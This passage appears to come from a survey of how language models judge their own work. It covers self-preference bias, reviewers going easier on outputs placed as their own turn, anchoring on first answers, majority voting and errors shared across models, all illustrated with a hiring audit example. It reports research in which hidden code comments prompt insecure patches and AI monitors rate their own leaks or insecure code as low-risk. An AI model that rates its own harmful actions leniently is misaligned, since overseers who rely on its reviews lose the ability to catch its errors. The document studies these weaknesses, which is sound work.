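Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. In one such pair, both answers explained how to clean a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. The researchers then measured how often each model chose its own answer from these pairs, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons in which it had written neither answer. They excluded models that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the quality gap was large.

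Some models favoured their own answers and others were biased against them. More capable models were often no fairer, and some were less fair. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time instead of choosing an overall winner.

However, their standard for calling two answers equal is fairly loose. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that the researchers allowed between "equal" answers. Some of the pairs must have contained a better answer, and a judge may have chosen its own answer because it was better.

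#### Choices without wording

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model chose the 20 it judged most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. Because all the selections came from the same sentences, a model's writing style could not identify it. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

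The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. Grok 4.3 went the other way, with its own selections 0.67 points lower. These gaps mix favouritism with quality, because nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections. Chae and colleagues separated the two with a statistical model of this form:

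score = overall average + judge's generosity + selector's quality + this selection's quality + β × own

"Own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so β is the number of extra points judges gave their own selections. With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same few scores. Without those two, β was 0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

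A second analysis kept all ten judges and let the bonus differ between them. The average bonus was again indistinguishable from zero, but individual judges typically differed from that average by about half a point. The officer relies on a single model, which could still favour its own decisions or be unusually hard on them.

Chae and colleagues also see the result as evidence against familiarity as a cause, since a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But their test is probably too weak to rule out familiarity for ordinary text, because a list of sentences that someone else wrote is much less characteristic of a model than a paragraph it wrote itself.

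### The same code as the user's text and as the model's own

Khullar and colleagues held the text constant and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They used three formats:

- In the baseline, the output appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, and the model rates it.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces an output and rates it within a single reply.
- In the previous-turn format, the output appears in the history as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.

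They report testing ten models, but their list has eleven. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from 2025. In one coding task, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and a reviewer rated its correctness. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code with instructions to do something insecure, kept the patches in which the model had followed them, and asked a reviewer to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the patch. The computer-use tasks included phishing emails, fake technical support and a simulated company in which an AI assistant could leak confidential documents.

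For the correctness task, GPT-5 wrote all the patches, and Khullar and colleagues ran the software's own tests to find out which ones worked. The table shows how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, measured by AUROC.

| Format | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | Not given |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

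In the baseline, GPT-5 ranked a broken patch above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs. With the same model and task, the rate rose to about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

GPT-5's AUROC fell because the extra leniency went mostly to broken patches. Uniform leniency would have left the AUROC unchanged, as in the earlier example of the five rejections. If the reviewer in that example adds its two points only to the unfair rejections, they score 8 and 5 against 8, 7 and 5 for the fair ones, and the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.5. An auditor could correct for uniform leniency by raising the pass mark, but when leniency is selective, a higher pass mark would also exclude good work.

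The other tasks had no tests to show which ratings were right, but the ratings moved in the same direction. In one setting, a reviewer was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, and reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

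#### Both the author and the position matter

In the correctness task, ratings became unreliable when a model reviewed a patch it had written and the software presented the patch as its own. Neither authorship nor position caused the drop alone. GPT-5 judged its own patches almost perfectly when they came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches almost perfectly even when the software presented them as Claude's. Other pairs of models showed the same pattern in the coding tasks, with the largest shifts when a model reviewed its own work.

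A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore be misled. If people or another model wrote the examples (off-policy), the reviewer may score 0.99 in the test but 0.89 on its own outputs (on-policy). The pass mark the company chose during the test would then let through more bad work than expected.

The pattern was less clear elsewhere. In the computer-use tasks with ready-made actions, ratings shifted even though the reviewer had not produced the action. The results for essays that the models had not written are hard to use, because the paper's text describes mostly favourable shifts while its ranking shows seven of ten models becoming harsher.

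#### Leniency without the earlier reasoning

Khullar and colleagues found the effect in models that had reasoned before producing the output, even though the researchers removed that reasoning before asking for the rating. The leniency therefore can't have come from rereading the earlier arguments, and the output and its position in the conversation were enough to produce it.

This makes self-review less reliable in products that drop earlier reasoning. If the officer asked her question in the original conversation with an older model, the reviewer would no longer see the two pages of reasoning that might reveal a problem, but it would still see the paragraph as its own message and judge it more leniently.

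More reasoning during the review didn't reliably reduce the effect either. When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason in the security task, the effect only sometimes weakened as the reasoning got longer. It possibly weakened because the stripped version of the conversation then looked less like something the model would have produced.

Khullar and colleagues do not determine the mechanism. One possibility, suggested by Lindsey's experiments with planted words, is that a model may disown a message labeled as its own if the message doesn't fit what it was about to say. The model could then disown another model's patch but would still accept its own as something it wrote, even without the reasoning.

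#### How far the results extend

The datasets and prompts in these experiments were simple. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions with many turns, or sessions in which the software had replaced the early part with a summary. They had limited opportunity to study seriously harmful actions that models took unprompted. The same-turn coding results also relied on a slight approximation, because the model was not asked to rate the patch when it wrote it. The researchers think this may have made the effect look smaller than it would be in real use.

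None of the tasks was a hiring decision. The coding results suggest that the payroll model would be more lenient in the original conversation than in a fresh session, but the officer can't use them to estimate how much more lenient.

### Labels that name the author

The officer might paste the paragraph into a fresh session and add that the model wrote it. Khullar and colleagues tried this with insecure patches. They told the reviewing model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers conclude that stating the author has little effect.

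Chae and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the second part of their experiment. For each judge, they paired 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had rated almost the same when it didn't know the source. They showed the judge every selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", one of which was false. The labels didn't name any model because Saraf and colleagues (2025) had found that the name "Claude" raised scores from several judges, which could be an effect of reputation.

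| Who made the selection | Average score with "your own selection" | Average score with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the score by about 0.4 points, and the true author made no measurable difference. A judge scored another model's selection as highly as its own when both had the same label. Familiarity can't explain the shift, because the selection didn't change.

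The two papers differ more in how they describe the effect of labels than in the size of the effect they measured. A shift of 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range, and 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. The labels looked weak to Khullar and colleagues next to the much larger effect of position. Chae and colleagues had no larger effect for comparison, and their 4,800 ratings were enough to detect a small shift with confidence. The tasks may matter too, because whether a patch contains a known security flaw is a fairly definite question, while judging the originality of a set of story ideas leaves more room for a label to influence the answer. Judging whether a rejection was fair is probably more like judging originality.

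A shift of this size would change some verdicts but not most. If a judge gives whole-number scores, an average rise of 0.42 could mean that 42 selections in 100 gain one point. Only those just below the pass mark would then pass.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, about 2% of the scale's range. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

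#### Harshness towards others

Chae and colleagues compared each labelled score with the same judge's earlier unlabelled scores to tell whether the judge had raised scores for work labelled as its own or lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Six of the ten judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to work labelled as its own and hardly changed its scores for the rest. GPT-5.5 left the scores of its supposed own work unchanged and took 0.34 points off work labelled as another model's.

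Claiming that a different model had rejected the applicant, to prevent leniency, could therefore lead the officer to make the reviewer too severe. With GPT-5.5, telling the truth about which model made the decision would have been closer to neutral than lying.

#### Assigned identities

Lehr and colleagues found evidence that a model's stated identity can matter more than its real one, though they studied names and companies rather than the models' own outputs. They had models match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's API, showed no preference between "GPT" and "Claude", choosing in GPT's favour 51% of the time. This rose to 91% when they told it in the instructions that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.4% when they told it that it was the competing model. Models also favoured their assigned identity when evaluating job candidates and technology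 proposals connected to it.

Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in one of their collections. GPT-4's score for its own summary was 0.73 when they labelled the XSUM summaries with the correct sources, but fell to 0.32 when they swapped the labels. On CNN/DailyMail, the same swap lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89. Labels can therefore strongly affect a choice between two texts, but the effect varies even between two sets of news summaries.

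### Holding to a first answer

The officer's question also invites the model to reconsider, which it may resist if it can see what it said before. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city. The models then received an answer said to come from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers sometimes left the first answer visible in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

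The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When it received no advice and could see its first answer, it never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a study of 19 models, also reports that models' evaluations may support their initial choices.

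Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the effect. The first was that the model copied its earlier answer without looking at the question again. They gave the model a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and presented a wrong answer as its own. The model changed this answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was rereading the question. The second explanation was that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything relevant was in the context, and the effect remained.

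In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model that the first answer had come from a different language model. It then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not significant. Seeing the answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the model took the answer to be its own. Telling the model that the answer was another model's was enough to remove this bias, whereas a statement about authorship had little effect on the ratings of insecure patches. The two findings are compatible, since telling a model that a message in the conversation isn't its own may cancel a bias that the conversation created, while telling it that a pasted text is its own may not be enough to create one.

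#### Too much respect for criticism

The same experiments found an error in the opposite direction. When the advice contradicted the model's first answer, the model often gave way too easily. Bayes' theorem shows how far its confidence should fall:

new confidence = c(1 − r) ÷ [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

If a model is 80% confident in its first answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. At that rate, the model in this example would drop to about 37% and switch. Gemma gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight.

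The two errors partly offset each other when the first answer was visible. When Gemma was given contrary advice, it changed its answer in 39.2% of cases if its first answer was visible and in 85.0% if it was hidden.

The wording of the officer's question could therefore affect the verdict as much as the facts do. If she asks the original conversation only whether the rejection was fair, the model may well stand by it. If she mentions that the applicant has complained, or that a colleague thinks the decision was wrong, the model may treat this as contrary advice and back down from a sound decision. Backing down under pressure is no better evidence of whether the decision was fair than standing by it. However, Kumaran and colleagues used questions about latitude, which have short, definite answers, and did not test judgements that come with written reasons.

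### When the officer should expect leniency

She should expect most of the leniency in the original conversation, where the model wrote the paragraph and sees it as its own message. Removing the earlier reasoning doesn't prevent this, and giving the reviewer more time to reason doesn't reliably prevent it. The same applies to a coding model that checks its patch before finishing its reply.

On the coding task, pasting the work into a fresh session as the user's text removed the drop in accuracy, even though the reviewer had written the patches. The safest wording in a fresh session names no author. "You rejected this applicant" may slightly raise the model's rating of the decision, and "another model rejected this applicant" may slightly lower it, by amounts that depend on the model. Asking about each reason separately, as Yang and colleagues did with each quality, may reduce any remaining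 preference.

She can't assume that her model has no bias, because the averages near zero include some models that judge their own work more gently and others that judge it more harshly. To test it, she would need rejections of known quality from several models, including some bad ones from her own. She would also have to present them exactly as she presents the real ones, since a model that is impartial about pasted text may not be impartial about its own messages.

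## Consistency checks and the errors that author and reviewer share

A model that judges its own work impartially can still approve a bad decision if it has the same misconception or gap in knowledge that caused it. Suppose another applicant's file lists six years' experience with the company's payroll software, but under the product's old name. The model doesn't recognise the name, so it rejects her for never having used the software. When the officer pastes the file and the rejection into a fresh session, the same model still doesn't recognise the name and finds the rejection accurate.

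The officer might try to guard against this by asking the model several times and trusting an answer it gives repeatedly. That helps only if the model's mistakes vary from one run to the next.

### Voting among several answers

Self-consistency means sampling several answers from one model and treating agreement among them as a sign of correctness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to get better answers to reasoning problems. It has three steps:

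1. Give the model the question, along with a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.
2. Sample several responses, with enough randomness that the reasoning differs.
3. Set the reasoning aside and choose the final answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, where aᵢ is the final answer in sample i:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the sample gave answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is a count of votes.

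In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem asks how far he rode between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B wrote a single answer, choosing the most probable token each time, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, while the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

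The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues found that agreement among samples was highly correlated with accuracy on these problems, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

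The vote covers only the final answer. In another example, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but gave slightly wrong population figures as its reason. Likewise, if five reviews all rejected the same output, their agreement would not confirm the reasons any of them gave.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. One has scattered errors, with a 70% chance of being right on each question. The other has fixed errors, so it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

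For the model with scattered errors, the majority of five samples is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

For the model with fixed errors, all five samples are the same, so voting changes nothing.

| | Scattered errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority of five is right | 83.7% | 70% |
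| All five samples agree | 17% | 100% |
| The answer is right when all five agree | 98.6% | 70% |

An auditor who sees five identical answers can't tell from them whether the model's errors vary from sample to sample or repeat. If they vary, she can be almost certain that the answer is right, but if they repeat, she has learned no more than she would have from one sample.

Voting can also lower accuracy, because it favours whichever answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. On a question where each sample has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 16.3% of the time.

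Real models make both kinds of error, in proportions that depend on the task. Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K but by only 1.7 points, from 79.0% to 80.7%, on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions. There was plenty of room to improve on CommonsenseQA, so the model probably made most of its remaining errors there in the majority of its samples.

### Disagreement as a warning

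Other methods use the same idea to flag doubtful answers instead of choosing among them. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) builds on the observation that when a model has learned about a subject, its samples tend to repeat the same facts, while invented facts differ between samples. For example, a model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi will consistently call him a footballer, but it may give "John Smith" a different profession each time because its training data contained little about him.

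To check a passage, they have the model write 20 more from the same prompt. In one version of the method, a language model then reads each new passage and answers whether it supports a given sentence of the original. "No" counts as 1, "yes" as 0 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

score = (1/20) × Σₙ xₙ

A sentence that 18 of the 20 new passages fail to support, with the other two supporting it, scores 0.9 and is probably invented.

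Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which human checkers had found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. They report that the method detected inaccurate sentences considerably better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities. It needs only the model's text, so an outside auditor could use it on a commercial model.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that imply each other. In the simpler version of their measure, p꜀ is the share of the samples in group c:

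semantic entropy = −Σ꜀ p꜀ ln p꜀

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69. Semantic entropy can still raise false alarms when it groups answers incorrectly. For example, when some answers about the launch of a television service gave the full date and others only the year, it counted them as different meanings.

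Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They say their method does not help with errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

The applicant with the renamed software falls into the excluded group. If the model never recognises the old name, all 20 new rejections will repeat the claim that she hasn't used the software. That sentence will score 0, the same as a fact the model gets right every time.

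### Asking the payroll model again

Asking the model again doesn't expose a stable bias, any more than it exposes a misconception, because the new answers share the bias. Voting can even strengthen it. In the earlier example of repeated screening, the model rejected the payroll applicant in 70% of new runs, but in 40% when the officer removed the career break. If the company tried to make screening more reliable by running each application several times and following the majority, it would probably reject the original application more than 70% of the time and the version without the break less than 40% of the time.

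| Decision based on | Rejected with the break | Rejected without it | Effect of the break (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Majority of 5 runs | 83.7% | 31.7% | 52 |
| Majority of 25 runs | 98.3% | 15.4% | 83 |

The more runs the company uses, the closer a tendency to penalise the break comes to guaranteeing this applicant's rejection. The decisions would also look more dependable, because a second vote would usually give the same result as the first.

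This happens because the break moves the applicant from one side of 50% to the other. If it instead raised the chance of rejection from 87% to 90%, a majority of five would reject the applicant about 98% of the time without the break and 99% with it. Voting would then shrink the effect from 3 points to less than 1. Voting can therefore do the most harm to applicants whose chance of rejection is near 50%.

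### Errors that repeat in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how common fixed errors are and whether existing methods can find them. The researchers took a model's main answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They called a wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 15 other answers meant the same thing.

They counted self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as a model improves, asking again may reveal a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

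The researchers then tried several detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set with self-consistent errors and another with the same number of varying errors. Both sets also included correct answers. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models and both subjects.

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
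| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy failed largely by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. It often did worse than guessing because some correct answers vary a little between samples, so they scored as more uncertain than the errors. The results for the other methods are more informative. Even a classifier with access to the model's activations had more trouble with these errors, which suggests that the model represents a consistent mistake much as it represents a fact.

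Adding a second model helped in every case. The researchers had the second model read the question and the first model's answer, then trained another classifier on the second model's activations. For checking Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the second model's size mattered more than its family. The AUROC was 0.825 without a second model. A small Qwen model raised it to 0.836 and a small Llama model to 0.845, while a large Qwen model raised it to 0.869 and a large Llama model to 0.879. The officer couldn't use this method with a commercial model because she has no access to its activations, but she could ask a second model for its own verdict.

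The second model helps because it often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But that figure leaves out cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time, and Llama is five times as large, so it will get many of the questions right.

### Errors that different models share

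Other evidence suggests that models' errors overlap more than this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and one run by HuggingFace, to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
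|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures don't contradict the 9.6%, because they leave out every question that either model got right. A second model may therefore correctly answer many questions that the first one got wrong, but when it also gets one wrong, it will often be wrong in the same way.

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. On the HuggingFace data, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

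Part of this last pattern could come from flawed tests. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, and these cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors for models that make few real ones. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so models would be expected to share more wrong answers than if they chose among the wrong options at random.

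Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

#### Shared errors in rating résumés

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

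This is the closest of their results to the payroll case, but it is hard to interpret because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. Any quirk in that rating appears in both models' measured errors. If the human's and the two models' ratings were equally noisy, with unrelated noise, the models' measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

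They then simulated a labour market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject. But the result means the officer should expect another company's model to agree with many rejections, whether or not they were right.

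#### A measure of similarity

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. It is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then:

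chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

For two models that average 80% on questions with four options, the agreement expected if they were unrelated is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κₚ is 0.097/0.347, or 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked as right, with an average correlation of 0.84. This may be partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the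 judge.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which did have an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of roughly equal accuracy from different developers, and found that κₚ was higher among the more capable ones. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used the HuggingFace leaderboard. Neither study shows that similarity causes the favourable marks. Goel and colleagues point out that showing this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

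### Reviewers from the same family and from other families

If shared errors weaken a review, a reviewer should do worst on its own answers and best on those of unrelated models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku, science and everyday knowledge. The reviewing model saw a problem and an answer, reasoned step by step, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The answer came from the same model, another model in its family (such as a small Llama model reviewed by a larger one), or a model from a different family.

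The instructions always described the answer as a student's, so any extra approval a model gave its own answers was not caused by a label identifying them as its own.

To measure the value of a review, Lu and colleagues imagine discarding every answer that the reviewer refuses and asking for a new one until it approves. They define the gain as the improvement in accuracy that this would eventually bring:

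gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In a trial with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, this figure predicted the actual improvements well.

Models gained least from reviewing their own answers, somewhat more from reviewing those of their own family, and most from reviewing other families' answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Reviewers also approved more wrong answers from models whose written solutions were similar to their own.

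Shared errors can explain this without any favouritism. A model reviewing its own wrong answers has already failed each of those problems at least once. When it reviews another family's wrong answers, it can solve some of the problems itself and notice that the results differ. Roytburg and colleagues found that this same difficulty explains most apparent self-preference. Lu and colleagues did not separate the two explanations, so some preference for familiar text may remain.

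Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "that's wrong" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A further check by the same model would then mostly repeat one it had already done.

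The averages may understate the advantage of using a reviewer from another model family, because Lu and colleagues counted DeepSeek and Qwen as separate families even though the four DeepSeek models in the study were built on Qwen models.

Reviews brought the largest gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. A reviewer can check a finished Sudoku by reading its rows, columns and boxes, which is much easier than solving it. To check an answer about chemistry or social science, it needs roughly the same knowledge as it would to answer the question. Judging an applicant's rejection is probably more like checking a chemistry answer, because a model that weighs a career break wrongly when it screens applicants has no simpler check that would reveal the mistake when it reviews the decision.

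All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, most of them much smaller than today's commercial models, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### What shared errors cost

The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rejections contain an error, and reviewers never object to a sound one. Suppose also that a reviewer from another model family misses 30% of the errors, while the original model misses 80%. These rates are illustrative and do not come from the studies.

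| | Misses 30% of errors | Misses 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that pass the review | 60 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Rejections still wrong if the company corrects the rest | 6% | 16% |
| Approved rejections that are wrong | 60 of 860 (7.0%) | 160 of 960 (16.7%) |
| Gain, as Lu and colleagues define it | 13.0 points | 3.3 points |

A second review helps only if it finds different errors. If the reviewer that misses 30% of errors does so at random, a second run would miss about 30% of the 60 that remained, leaving about 18. If it misses the same errors every time, the second run would approve the same 60 again. The company would have paid for a second review that caught nothing new, and its records would show that all 60 rejections had passed twice.

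### What agreement can show

When the model gives the same answer in many runs, the officer can be fairly sure that random sampling didn't produce it, but she still doesn't know whether the answer is right or the model is repeating the same error. Disagreement is easier to use. If the model accepts the payroll applicant in two runs out of five, she knows that the decision was close and that a person should review it.

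To find out how reliable the model is when its answers agree, she needs cases with known answers. Suppose experts have settled 100 factual questions from old applications, such as whether a candidate had used certain software. If the model gives the same answer five times on 80 of them and is wrong on 12 of those, its unanimous answers are right about 85% of the time on such questions. She could test a second model on the same cases and count how many of the 12 errors it repeats. That would be a better guide to its independence than which company made it.

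Few companies have a comparable set of rejections they know to be fair or unfair. The officer would learn more about fairness by comparing repeated runs with and without the career break, as in the earlier example.

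## How well models find and correct their own mistakes

Some mistakes involve neither missing information nor a shared misconception. Suppose another applicant for the payroll post has held three management jobs, lasting two years and six months, one year and nine months, and one year. Her total of five years and three months meets the advertised requirement of five years. The model leaves out the last job, writes that she has four years and three months of experience, and rejects her. A reviewer with the application only needs to add three numbers to find the mistake.

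To fix this, the reviewer must notice that the paragraph contains an error (detection), find the step that went wrong (location) and work out what should replace it (correction). A model may manage one of these and fail at another. Tyen and colleagues reported an example in their 2024 paper, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. The officer mostly needs the model to detect errors, because she can locate and correct them herself, but a coding model that repairs its own patch without help must do all three.

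### Detecting an error and explaining it

Early results on detection were encouraging. In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), models answered open questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was correct, called P(True). On multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, the larger models were well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely were right. Their P(True) estimates improved when they saw many of their own samples before judging one. If this helps for the same reason as self-consistency, it will do little against errors that repeat in every sample.

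A low probability would tell the officer that something was wrong, but not what. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compares what a model can detect with what it can put into words, using three measures:

- **G:** the average quality of one answer from the model
- **D:** the quality of the best of several answers, as chosen by a discriminator, a model that predicts whether an answer has faults
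- **C:** the quality of the best of several answers, when the choice depends on how serious a fault the model's written critiques identify

Suppose G is 60, D is 75 and C is 68. The difference between G and D means the model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. The difference between D and C means it detects some faults that its critiques don't explain.

On three simple tasks, including addition and alphabetical ordering, the critique score (C) was higher than the discriminator score (D). But people had checked whether each critique was valid, and the discriminator had no such help. Similar outside help also inflated many later results on self-correction.

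### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

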